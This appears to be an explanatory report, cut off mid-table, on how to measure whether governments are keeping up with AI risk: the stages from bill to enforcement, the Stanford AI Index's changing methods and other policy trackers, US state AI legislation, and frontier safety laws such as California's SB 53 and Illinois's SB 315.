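# Are governments keeping up with AI risk? Measuring proposals, laws, international agreements and compliance

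## What it means for a government to respond to AI risk, and how that is measured

Governments began to write policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the second half of the 2010s, mostly as national strategies and voluntary guidelines. After generative AI, which produces text and images on request, came into wide use at the end of 2022, many governments moved on to binding law. The risks they consider range from fraud, fake media and biased hiring software to attacks on critical systems and, at the extreme, loss of control over highly autonomous AI. Whether governments are keeping up with these risks depends on their *responsiveness*, which is how much, and how fast, their policy on AI risk changes as the risk changes. Most published figures count bills, laws or signatures, so they cover the policy but not the risk.

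### From a proposal to a duty that someone enforces

A domestic policy goes through several stages and can stop at any of them. It usually starts as a bill that a legislator or minister introduces. It becomes law, the step called *enactment*, when the legislature passes it and the head of state or government approves it. An enacted law may have no effect for months or years, because many statutes set a later date for their *entry into force*, and some set a different date for each chapter. The government must then name an authority to apply the law, fund that authority and hire people who understand the technology. Enforcement comes last, when the authority demands documents, orders changes or fines a company.

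International agreements often begin with a declaration, which is a *voluntary commitment*, meaning a published promise that no law or treaty enforces. Some declarations lead to a treaty. A state's *signature* on a treaty expresses formal support but usually does not yet bind the state to the treaty's duties. *Ratification* does, and in many countries it needs the consent of parliament. A treaty normally sets how many ratifications it needs before it enters into force, and it then binds only the states that have agreed to it. *Compliance* means doing what the treaty requires, and *verification* is how the parties check each other's compliance. A treaty on AI will mostly concern what companies do, so a state that ratifies one may have to pass a domestic law to comply.

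Outsiders can see the early steps of a government's response far better than the late ones. Parliaments publish bills and treaty offices publish signatures, but information about money and staff is harder to find. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, lists enforcement budgets among the data that were hard to obtain, because the laws do not contain them.

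### The measures

Seven measures recur in the cases that follow. In the table, an *AI-related* bill or law is one that a tracker counts as being about AI under its own definition. A *mandate* is a legal duty on those who build or use AI systems, as opposed to a study, a subsidy or a ban on one misuse.

| Measure | Definition | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proposals | AI-related bills introduced in a given period | Sponsors can file the same text several times |
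| Enactment rate | Laws enacted divided by bills introduced, in the same legislature and period | It falls when legislators file more bills, even if they also pass more laws |
| Share of laws containing mandates | Laws with at least one mandate, divided by all AI-related laws enacted | A trivial duty counts as much as a heavy one |
| Time from proposal to binding duty | Time between a bill's introduction and the day its first mandate applies | Stalled bills have no end date and drop out, so the average looks too short |
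| Ratifications per signature | Ratifying states divided by signing states | A young treaty scores low because of its age |
| Compliance score | A rating of how far a party does what an agreement requires, such as scholars of arms control treaties assign | It is only as good as the verification behind it |
| Number of non-participating states | States that have not joined an agreement, have left it or decline to endorse it | It gives every state equal weight, though developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest models |

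These measures can differ widely for the same country. In a hypothetical country, legislators introduce 200 AI-related bills in one year and enact 20. Of those 20 laws, 4 contain mandates, while the other 16 set up study commissions, fund AI in schools or ban a single misuse such as sexual deepfakes. One of the 4 mandates is in force, and the authority responsible for it has not opened any cases.

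This legislature is one of the busiest in the world by number of proposals. It has enacted 20 of its 200 bills, or 10 percent. Four of those laws contain mandates, which is 20 percent of the laws but only 2 percent of the bills. One duty is in force, equal to half of one percent of the bills, and there has been no enforcement. A minister and an opposition critic could therefore use accurate figures to give very different accounts of the government's response.

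Each of the figures is hard to interpret, even on its own. If legislators file 400 bills the next year and enact 24, the enactment rate drops from 10 to 6 percent, although the country has enacted more laws than before. If the three dormant mandates take effect the year after that, the number in force quadruples without any action by the legislature. Zero enforcement could mean that the authority has no staff, that the duty is three weeks old, or that every company obeys it.

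Real enactment rates have the same problem. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of proposals on labelling AI-generated content, covers 43 legislative texts, of which 7 became law, or about 16 percent. Most of the rejected texts failed because the legislative session ended, which automatically kills every pending bill, so their failure is little evidence of what legislators thought of the idea. The 16 percent also combines several legislatures with very different rates. In this set, the US Congress enacted none of its ten bills, while the European Union enacted the one text it contributed, a rate of 100 percent.

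### What passes for AI regulation

Each of these measures depends on a decision about what to include. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* covers a range of policies that are all called AI regulation. The British government's 2023 white paper on a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" is at one end, with no legally binding requirements and no bill. The EU's AI Act is at the other end. It covers AI systems across the economy, sorts them by risk and backs its rules with fines. The study warns that people who mistake voluntary guidance (*soft law*) for binding rules (*hard law*) will believe they have protection that does not exist, which it calls "a false sense of safety".

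To address this, the paper proposes a taxonomy of eleven metrics. Some describe the rules themselves: whether they have been adopted, whether they are new or adapt older law, whether they target a technology or particular uses, and whether they apply before or after harm occurs. Others describe enforcement, such as who enforces the rules, what sanctions are available, and whether the regulator has technical expertise. The rest cover whom the rules apply to, how mature the country's other digital law is, how far the rules fit international frameworks, and whom the government consulted.

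The study applied this scheme to five early examples of AI regulation, chosen because their content was binding or intended to be: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in the United States, China's interim measures on generative AI, and bills in Canada and Brazil. By the time of publication, only the EU and Chinese measures were law. President Trump had revoked the American order, the Canadian bill seemed permanently stalled, and Brazil's had passed only one chamber. The taxonomy is descriptive and produces no score, so readers cannot use it to rank governments, but it can keep them from counting a white paper and a statute as two regulations.

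### Direction, weight and pace

Even a count limited to binding law would not measure responsiveness, because a law can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Executive Order 14110 had required developers of the most powerful models to report on them to the government. In January 2025 Trump replaced it with an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI", which would have added one to a running tally of AI orders. At about the same time the EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, which would not have changed a tally of enacted laws. To track direction, someone has to read each text and code it as tightening, loosening or neither, but the best-known count, the annual Stanford AI Index, is essentially a count of laws passed.

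It is harder to measure how much laws matter than to count them. One *frontier safety law*, a law that requires developers of the most capable general models to assess, disclose or reduce severe risks, may matter more than fifty statutes on fake campaign videos. The best recent evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) that breaks each legal text into its separate provisions. The twenty jurisdictions, which include the EU, host no developer of frontier models but are influential as markets or rule-makers. The paper covers four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in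 binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample requires a model developer to have its model evaluated. Schwab and colleagues point out that ordinary trackers miss this because they record which instruments a country has and their status, but not what duties those instruments impose or on whom.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different sample. It rates 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness and finds most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in verification, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent have reasonably stable arrangements for, among other things, reporting AI incidents and near misses. The conference is based in Beijing, and its contributors include Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which have a stake in how AI is regulated. The report also relies on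 public documents, so it measures arrangements on paper. If anything, this should make governments look better prepared than they are, so the gaps it reports are more believable.

Giving each law a weight and adding up the weights requires someone to choose them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that comparison across jurisdictions often rests on subjective interpretation, which makes results hard to reproduce. A raw count is crude, but two people who follow the same rules will get the same number. The share of laws containing mandates is a fair compromise because it needs one yes-or-no judgement per law.

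Counts of policies do not measure the pace of AI itself, which is the other half of the definition. In November 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and the range of uncertainty is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR cautioned that progress on messier tasks, which are harder to grade, may not have sped up as much, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders cannot check most of the grounds for the estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment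 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The other finding came out in December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside a British ministry, had built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do without them, but not what a member of the public could get it to do (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

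Neither figure measures risk directly, and laws and AI capabilities have no common unit, but they can be compared roughly using the time it takes for a proposal to become a binding duty. If AI progress speeds up, a government that legislates at the same speed as before falls further behind. For example, if a legislature takes three years and AI now improves at twice its earlier rate, AI makes about six years' worth of progress at the old rate in that time.

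Acting quickly has drawbacks, however. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, from April 2021, dealt with particular uses of AI, such as social scoring. Generative AI took off while the Act was still being negotiated, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models before it was adopted in 2024. If the Act had passed sooner, it would have lacked those rules. The American executive order needed no vote in Congress, which made it faster to issue but also let a new president revoke it on his first day in office.

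### Restraint as a policy

A government with few AI laws may have chosen to have few. One reason to do so is that older laws already apply to AI. American agencies have issued guidance on how hiring software can violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, and on how the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a company uses AI to refuse someone credit or insurance. A tracker of AI statutes includes neither these older laws nor the guidance. Sector-by-sector rules are also easier to adapt as the technology changes, and new rules that overlap with existing ones create legal uncertainty and compliance costs.

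There is also disagreement about what a given state can achieve. Schwab and colleagues describe the position of Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation. He argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that international instruments cannot bind a United States determined to control its own AI development. He therefore thinks countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people and firms use AI models rather than on how the models are built. Schwab and colleagues think the published record cannot yet settle the matter, but they argue that these countries could close several gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement.

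The argument that existing law is enough is strong for ordinary harms and much weaker for severe ones. Liability requires an injured person to show cause and fault, which is difficult when a system is opaque, and it is of little use when the damage cannot be undone. The claim that rules would make a country lose its AI industry is also weaker than it sounds. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* points to China, which has strict rules and a leading industry. This one example shows that an AI industry can survive strict rules, but it does not show that the rules did no harm.

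Restraint and neglect both appear as a row of zeros in a table, so telling them apart takes other evidence. A government that has chosen restraint can usually point to a published decision, existing laws it is relying on, and someone whose job is to monitor the technology. Britain had all of these to some degree: a white paper that set out its approach, sector regulators, and the AI Security Institute. Monitoring does not by itself lead to action. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost every body that evaluates AI models lacks the power to act on what it finds.

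## Counting AI laws worldwide: the Stanford AI Index

The best-known worldwide count of AI laws comes from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). The Index has also counted US federal AI regulations, national AI strategies and mentions of AI in parliaments. Stanford HAI changed its methods in both 2025 and 2026, so a reader who combines figures from two editions can mistake a rise for a fall.

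### How the Index finds a law

Until 2025, the AI Index counted laws by keyword search. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) searched the text of laws on the legislative websites of 114 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. It included only laws that the national legislature had passed and that had received final approval, such as a president's signature, and it left out laws that had since been repealed. If a parliament added AI to an older law, the report counted that law in the year of the addition. The count was 40 laws for 2024 and 204 since 2016, from 39 countries.

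Such a search picks up laws that have little to do with AI. France's only entry for 2024 is a law from 2021 that merged two media regulators. It counts because a 2024 amendment lets the merged regulator use AI, for example to look for pirated content.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) shows how common this is. Two people read each law and rated its relevance to AI, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 28 laws they found for 2023, they rated only 2 as highly relevant and 18 as moderately relevant. The other 8 mentioned AI in passing, as an earlier American spending act did when it encouraged agencies to consider training workers in fields such as energy, cybersecurity and AI. Stanford HAI dropped these ratings from the next edition.

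For Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) the institute switched to data from Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based database of digital regulation. It also narrowed the count to the G20, a group of 19 large countries, the European Union and the African Union. The new process, which Stanford HAI describes in an appendix, has five steps:

1. An AI agent opens a fixed list of legislative websites and searches each one for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm".
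2. A language model, Google's Gemini, reads each text the agent has collected, decides whether it is AI-relevant legislation and discards the rest.
3. The model reads the remaining texts again and records what each one covers, which agency is responsible for it and whether it is in fact enacted law. It also notes the number and title of each law, so that no law counts twice.
4. The model copies out the passages that support its decisions.
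5. Stanford staff check every law that the software has included.

The last step can remove a law that does not belong, but it cannot recover one that the agent missed or the model discarded. The appendix gives no error rate for the earlier steps and does not say how relevant a text must be to pass step 2. The new method searches for more terms than the old keyword search but keeps only the texts that the model classifies as relevant, so it can raise one country's total and lower another's.

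### A collapse that did not happen

The 2026 edition reports 11 AI laws for 2025, while the previous edition reported 40 for 2024. These figures may not be comparable because, according to a footnote in the 2026 edition, the method has changed and the charts cover only the G20. Readers who miss the footnote could take the difference as a drop of more than 70 percent in one year.

Coverage explains much of the drop. Belgium and Portugal, neither of which is a G20 member in its own right, passed 10 of the 40 laws in the old count. The country chart in the 2025 edition shows 36 of the 40, of which G20 countries passed 19. Russia passed 7 of those 19, yet the new method counts only 5 Russian laws in ten years. The other G20 countries in the chart passed 12 laws in 2024, or at most 16 if they also passed the four missing from the chart, so their total is not far from 11.

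Totals for countries that appear in both editions show the effect of the new method more directly, because they aren't affected by other countries dropping out of the sample. The right-hand column below covers one more year than the left, so its figures should be the same or higher.

| Country | AI-related laws 2016–2024, 2025 edition | AI-related laws 2016–2025, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
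| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

Four of the eight totals fell. The change in method must explain most of Russia's fall, because Russia did not repeal three-quarters of its AI laws in a year. The relevance test may have removed Russian laws that mention AI in passing, while the wider search terms may have added Japanese laws. China's total, which is not in the table, fell from four laws to one.

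The new series on its own shows no collapse in 2025. Its country totals add up to 96 laws, 11 of them from 2025. The new method finds none in 2016, so the other 85 date from 2017 to 2024, an average of between 10 and 11 a year, which is about the same as in 2025. Counts were low at the start of that period and rose later, so some recent years were probably above the average and 2025 may have been a modest dip.

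Many readers will see the G20 figures as a running total in Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026). This version uses only the new data, so it avoids the break between editions. However, a running total cannot fall, so it would reach a new high even if the whole G20 passed only one AI law in 2026.

### Mentions of AI in parliament

The Index also used to count mentions of AI in the records of parliamentary debates. The 2024 edition gives 2,175 mentions for 2023, up from 1,247 the year before. The 2025 edition gives 1,557 for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024, a rise of 21 percent, and applies one rule to both years. Comparing its 2024 figure with the older edition's 2023 figure would instead show a fall of 13 percent.

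The counts differ between editions mainly because, for the 2025 edition, researchers counted each legislative session once, however many times speakers mentioned AI in it. This rule is given in a footnote, and the older edition states no such rule. The sample also shrank, from 80 countries to 73 plus Hong Kong and Macao. The footnote describes the resulting differences as minor, but the total for 2023 fell by 28 percent. Britain's count fell by more than half, from 1,490 mentions in 2016–2023 to 710 in 2016–2024, and Spain replaced it at the top of the ranking.

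The new once-per-session rule is defensible, since one long debate on AI should probably not outweigh ten short ones. But it limits China to at most one mention a year, whatever its legislators discuss. The National People's Congress does not publish full proceedings, so the researchers search only one document a year, the premier's report on the government's work.

Even a consistent count of mentions of AI in parliament would measure attention rather than policy, because it would include calls to subsidise AI as well as calls to restrict it. Stanford HAI found that countries whose parliaments discuss AI more also tend to pass more AI laws, although Belgium, Portugal and Russia are exceptions. The 2026 edition has no figure for mentions, so the consistent series ends in 2024.

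### Fifty-eight regulations in a year of deregulation

The method for counting US federal regulations has stayed nearly the same. Researchers search for "artificial intelligence" in the Federal Register, the official journal where more than 430 agencies publish their rules. They count executive orders and interpretive statements as regulations, along with binding rules. They found 1 regulation for 2016, 25 for 2023, 59 for 2024 and 58 for 2025.

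Federal AI policy reversed between 2024 and 2025, although these numbers hardly changed. The busiest agency in 2024 was the Department of Health and Human Services, with 14 regulations. In 2025 the Executive Office of the President issued by far the most, with 28, according to Stanford HAI. These include Trump's replacement for Biden's order on AI safety and an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Each counts as one regulation, just as Biden's order did in 2023.

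Not all of the 28 documents loosen rules. One promotes AI education in schools. Another, from Biden's last days in office, offers federal land for data centres that meet conditions including clean energy and strong cybersecurity. The 28 is also not strictly a share of the 58, because a regulation issued by several agencies is counted once for each agency.

Stanford HAI's examples for 2025 also include the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a January 2025 rule that tightened export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some AI models (the numerical values a model learns in training). The Trump administration rescinded it in May, so a count of the rules in force at the end of 2025 would have to exclude it.

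For the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI's coders labelled laws and regulations as *restrictive* if they limited AI, for instance through rules on facial recognition, and as *expansive* if they built up a country's AI capacity, for instance through public supercomputers. A text could be both or neither. Among US regulations, 4 were expansive and 1 was restrictive in 2020, compared with 3 expansive and 10 restrictive in 2023. Later editions do not have these labels, so the labelled data end just before the largest change of direction in federal AI policy so far.

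Not every AI-related law limits AI. Among the 2023 national laws with more than a passing connection to AI, the coders labeled 13 expansive and 8 restrictive. The restrictive group had grown slowly over several years.

If Stanford HAI brought the labels back, it would need a third category for orders that remove safety rules, because they neither build anything, such as a supercomputer, nor restrict anything.

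### The Index's own cautions

Stanford HAI warns that its counts may understate policymaking, because a large omnibus bill with many AI provisions counts as one law. The yearly American defence act, for example, combines smaller bills that legislators first proposed separately. Stanford HAI also warns that the counts don't measure how significant the laws are.

These two problems do not cancel out. The first makes the total too low for countries that legislate in large packages, which distorts comparisons between countries. The second would remain even if every provision had its own entry.

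A third caution applies to national AI strategies, the documents in which governments set out their plans for the technology. The 2026 edition uses data from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and notes that the results reflect "policy intent rather than actual progress" because they record what governments have published, not how well they have carried it out. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, which shows that interest has spread well beyond the countries that build AI models.

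Strategy counts are an especially poor guide to how governments respond to new risks. The 2024 edition lists 75 strategies, starting with Canada's in March 2017. The peak year was 2019, with 24, and 67 had appeared by the end of 2022, when generative AI was only just reaching the public. A country that published a strategy in 2019 is still counted, whether or not it has reconsidered that strategy since.

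The underlying records can also be poorly sourced. For some countries, including Iran and Israel, the researchers could not find the strategy itself and relied on a news article about it. The 2024 edition's timeline includes North Korea but not South Korea, and its source for the North Korean strategy is a press release on a South Korean government website. This looks like a mix-up, which changes the worldwide total by one at most but would mislead anyone studying either country.

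### What other trackers add

Three other projects collect information that the AI Index leaves out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN), a database of national AI policies. Georgetown University's AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) collects legal and policy texts. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, an index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, grades governments. Its first edition, in 2021, rated and ranked 30 countries on 12 metrics, and the center soon expanded it to 50 countries. The 2025 edition sorts countries into tiers.

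| Tracker | What it includes | Who enters the data | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI's AI Index | Enacted national laws in G20 countries | Software, then Stanford staff | How many AI-related laws did a country pass in a given year? |
| GAIIN | Strategies, laws, funding programmes, public bodies and guidance | Largely government officials | What does a government report that it is doing? |
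| AGORA | Full texts of laws, rules and standards, including proposals, with a strong American focus | Researchers who read and label each text | Which texts deal with a given risk, or use a given tool? |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy's index | AI policies and practices of whole countries | A network of policy experts | How does a country compare with others on democratic values? |

GAIIN has the widest scope and can include activity that never becomes a statute, such as a new testing institute. Its weakness is that governments largely report their own activity. Officials have good reason to add new programmes but little reason to delete those that have lost their funding. The number of entries may also rise only because a ministry has caught up on its reporting.

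AGORA is the most useful of the four for questions about content. Its labels cover the risks that a text addresses and the tools it uses, such as evaluation, disclosure or licensing. A user can search for enacted texts that require developers to evaluate their models and then read the clauses. Labelling takes time, and the collection is far from complete outside the United States, so it is a good source on what American law requires but a poor basis for ranking countries.

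The tiers in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* are easy to read, but they depend on what the Center for AI and Digital Policy has chosen to reward. The center also campaigns for particular policies, including liability rules for AI systems and a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights. Democratic values are reasonable to measure, but they are a different subject from severe risk. A government could protect privacy and consult the public on every AI law and still have no rule for a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

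### What the counts can show about severe risks

The most serious gap in the Index is the EU's own legislation. In the 2025 and 2026 editions, the worldwide count covers only laws passed by individual countries. The 40 laws for 2024 therefore exclude the AI Act, although they include Austria's entry, a law that creates an advisory centre with a budget of €700,000 a year. Stanford HAI counted binding EU measures separately in the 2024 edition and found 32 for 2023. It dropped that count from the next edition, so it has no EU figure for 2024, the year the AI Act was passed.

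The worldwide count also omits American frontier safety laws, because states passed them. California's SB 53, which requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols, appears only in the Index's separate tally of state laws. The worldwide count therefore includes neither the EU's nor California's laws on the most dangerous AI systems.

The laws the index counts are mostly about subjects other than AI. The 2025 edition describes five from 2024, including the Austrian and French ones. Belgium's law sets up a committee to advise the government. Latvia's requires labels on AI-generated content in paid political advertising, and Russia's governs the use of anonymised personal data for AI development. None of the five puts duties on the developers of powerful models. Stanford HAI chose them to show a range of issues, so they are not a random sample, but they fit the 2024 edition's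 finding that few AI-related laws are mainly about AI.

A worldwide count does show that national legislatures rarely wrote AI into law before 2017 and now do so every year in several large countries. The activity is uneven, with the United States and South Korea passing 42 of the 96 laws in the G20 series.

The count cannot show whether governments are reducing severe risks, or even trying to. The best evidence on that still comes from breaking laws into provisions, as Schwab and colleagues did for twenty jurisdictions. Two readers could do something similar for the 96 G20 laws in a few weeks, recording whether each law contains a mandate, whether the mandate applies to developers of general-purpose models, and whether the law tightens or loosens earlier rules. Much of the raw material exists, because Digital Policy Alert's software already extracts each law's objectives and stores supporting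 quotations, but the 2026 chapter gives only totals by year and country, with four laws as examples.

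## US state legislatures: over a thousand bills a year

US states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, six times as many as Congress passed in the ten years from 2016 to 2025. In 2020 the states passed fewer than 10. California, Texas and New York passed 42 of the 150, while Missouri and Rhode Island had never passed an AI-related law as of 2025.

### Bills and laws since 2023

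MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, counts fewer than 200 AI-related state bills in 2023 and 635 in 2024 in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Of the 2024 bills, 99 became law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 bills introduced in 2025, with at least one in every state, of which 144 became law.

Figures for 2026 come from other trackers. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) of New York University (NYU) counted 109 laws by July 1. His research centre publishes its full-year totals each December.

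| Year | AI-related bills | AI-related laws | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | – | – |
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| 2026 | Over 1,500 | 109 by July 1 | – |

States passed 45 percent more AI-related laws in 2025 than the year before, but the share of bills that became law fell because the number of bills grew by 90 percent. A rate of 12 percent is fairly normal for a state legislature, since MultiState says that fewer than 15 percent of state bills on all subjects become law on average.

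By July 1, 2025, states had enacted 121 of the 159 laws NYU counted for that year, or 76 percent. If the same share holds in 2026, the year will end with roughly 143 laws. That would be just under 10 percent of the 1,500 bills Engine counted, another fall in the enactment rate, although this figure combines counts from two trackers.

### What distorts the enactment rate

In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce the same text in both chambers. MultiState counts each pair of New York's *companion bills* as two bills, but as only one law if the text passes. If, say, 200 of the 1,208 bills in 2025 were second copies, the share of distinct proposals that became law would be 14 percent, compared with 12 percent of all bills.

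Two-year sessions also distort bill counts and yearly passage rates. In 2026, 44 states began the second year of a session, and 23 of them let unfinished bills carry over from 2025. In the other 21, a sponsor has to file the bill again, so adding up the two years counts it twice. Where bills carry over, a bill can be introduced in one year and passed in the next. BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, lists Illinois's SB 315, a frontier safety law, as introduced on January 24, 2025, and passed on May 29, 2026. In yearly figures, it lowers the passage rate for 2025 and raises the rate for 2026. A single rate for the whole session would avoid this.

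The number of bills also doesn't show what they propose. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* page, a second bill with the same title as SB 315 went back to a committee on May 22, a week before SB 315 passed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a third bill with a very similar name, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

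### Three totals for the same year

MultiState counts 144 state AI laws for 2025, Stanford HAI 150 and NYU 159. The totals are close, but they do not cover the same laws.

| Tracker | Laws in 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 144 | Anything its clients treat as AI policy, including self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, study groups and budget items |
| Stanford HAI | 150 | Laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence" |
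| NYU | 159 | Laws on AI as one of eight topics in technology policy, with data centres as a separate topic |

MultiState counts laws on self-driving cars that never use the words "artificial intelligence", while Stanford HAI does not. Stanford HAI can also count a law that MultiState leaves out because it mentions AI only in passing. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) is the source of NYU's total, which would be even higher if it included that year's 37 data centre laws.

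A narrower definition of an AI bill reduces the count far more. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, covers only bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI. Of the 210 it found in 42 states, 20 had passed by October.

Topic counts have the same weakness. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (University of Florida Public Utility Center, 2026) sorts a preliminary dataset of bills by theme. Government use of AI leads with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection with 113. It found only 64 bills on deepfakes or biometrics, yet MultiState counts 67 deepfake *laws* for the same year. Either the two sort bills very differently, or the Florida dataset is missing many.

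### What the 2025 laws require

MultiState also sorts laws by who they bind. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) covers the 136 laws states had enacted by November 21, and the company later extended the breakdown to all 144.

| Type of law | By November 21 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | 67 |
| Puts mandates on private developers or users of AI | 26 | 28 |
| Contains no mandate | 26 | 27 |
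| Puts mandates only on public bodies | 19 | 22 |
| Total | 136 | 144 |

Nearly half of the laws concern deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Most of these target the person who makes or shares the fake, though a few put duties on websites. Texas, for instance, requires apps and websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. The laws without mandates include one that sets up a study group in Mississippi and one that allows tests of self-driving vehicles in Connecticut.

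About 19 percent of the year's laws impose mandates on companies. The share with mandates rises to 35 percent when laws that bind only public bodies are included. California's police, for example, must now disclose when they used AI to write a report.

Most of the mandates on companies are narrow. Of the 26 laws that MultiState described in November, 15 apply to businesses that use AI for one purpose or in one field. California requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human, and Nevada bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision on whether to cut off service in an emergency. Another six deal with companion chatbots or with AI in health care, such as an Oregon law that reserves certain nursing titles for humans. One extends an older Utah disclosure rule, and only four put broad duties on developers.

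Among those four, only California's SB 53 requires developers to guard against severe risks. New York's RAISE Act became the second such law in December. That makes two frontier safety laws out of 144 (1.4 percent), or one for about every 600 AI-related bills that state legislators introduced. A third law, California's AB 316, has some bearing on severe risk because it stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. It could help victims after a disaster, but it does not require anyone to take precautions.

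Few companies build frontier models, and a single law in a state where they all do business can bind them all, so a share this small does not prove neglect.

### Frontier safety laws, from SB 1047 to Illinois

California's legislature passed the first American bill of this kind, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it much more demanding than the EU's AI Act. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost at least $100 million, as well as some modified versions of large models. Developers would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely. Operators of computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. The bill capped the largest fines at 10 percent of the cost of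 the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. His objection applies at least as well to SB 53, so that bill's lighter duties probably mattered more to him than its scope.

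SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk, and then follow it. It must also publish a report before it releases a new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

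Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Among other changes, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also removed a requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. Instead, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of these assessments and keeps it confidential. CSIS found that in July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, then removed it before the final version.

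New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became milder in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19 (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026), and a 2026 amendment brought it close to SB 53. Early versions had also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but neither provision survived. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

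Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed with almost unanimous support from both parties, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed this one.

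| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
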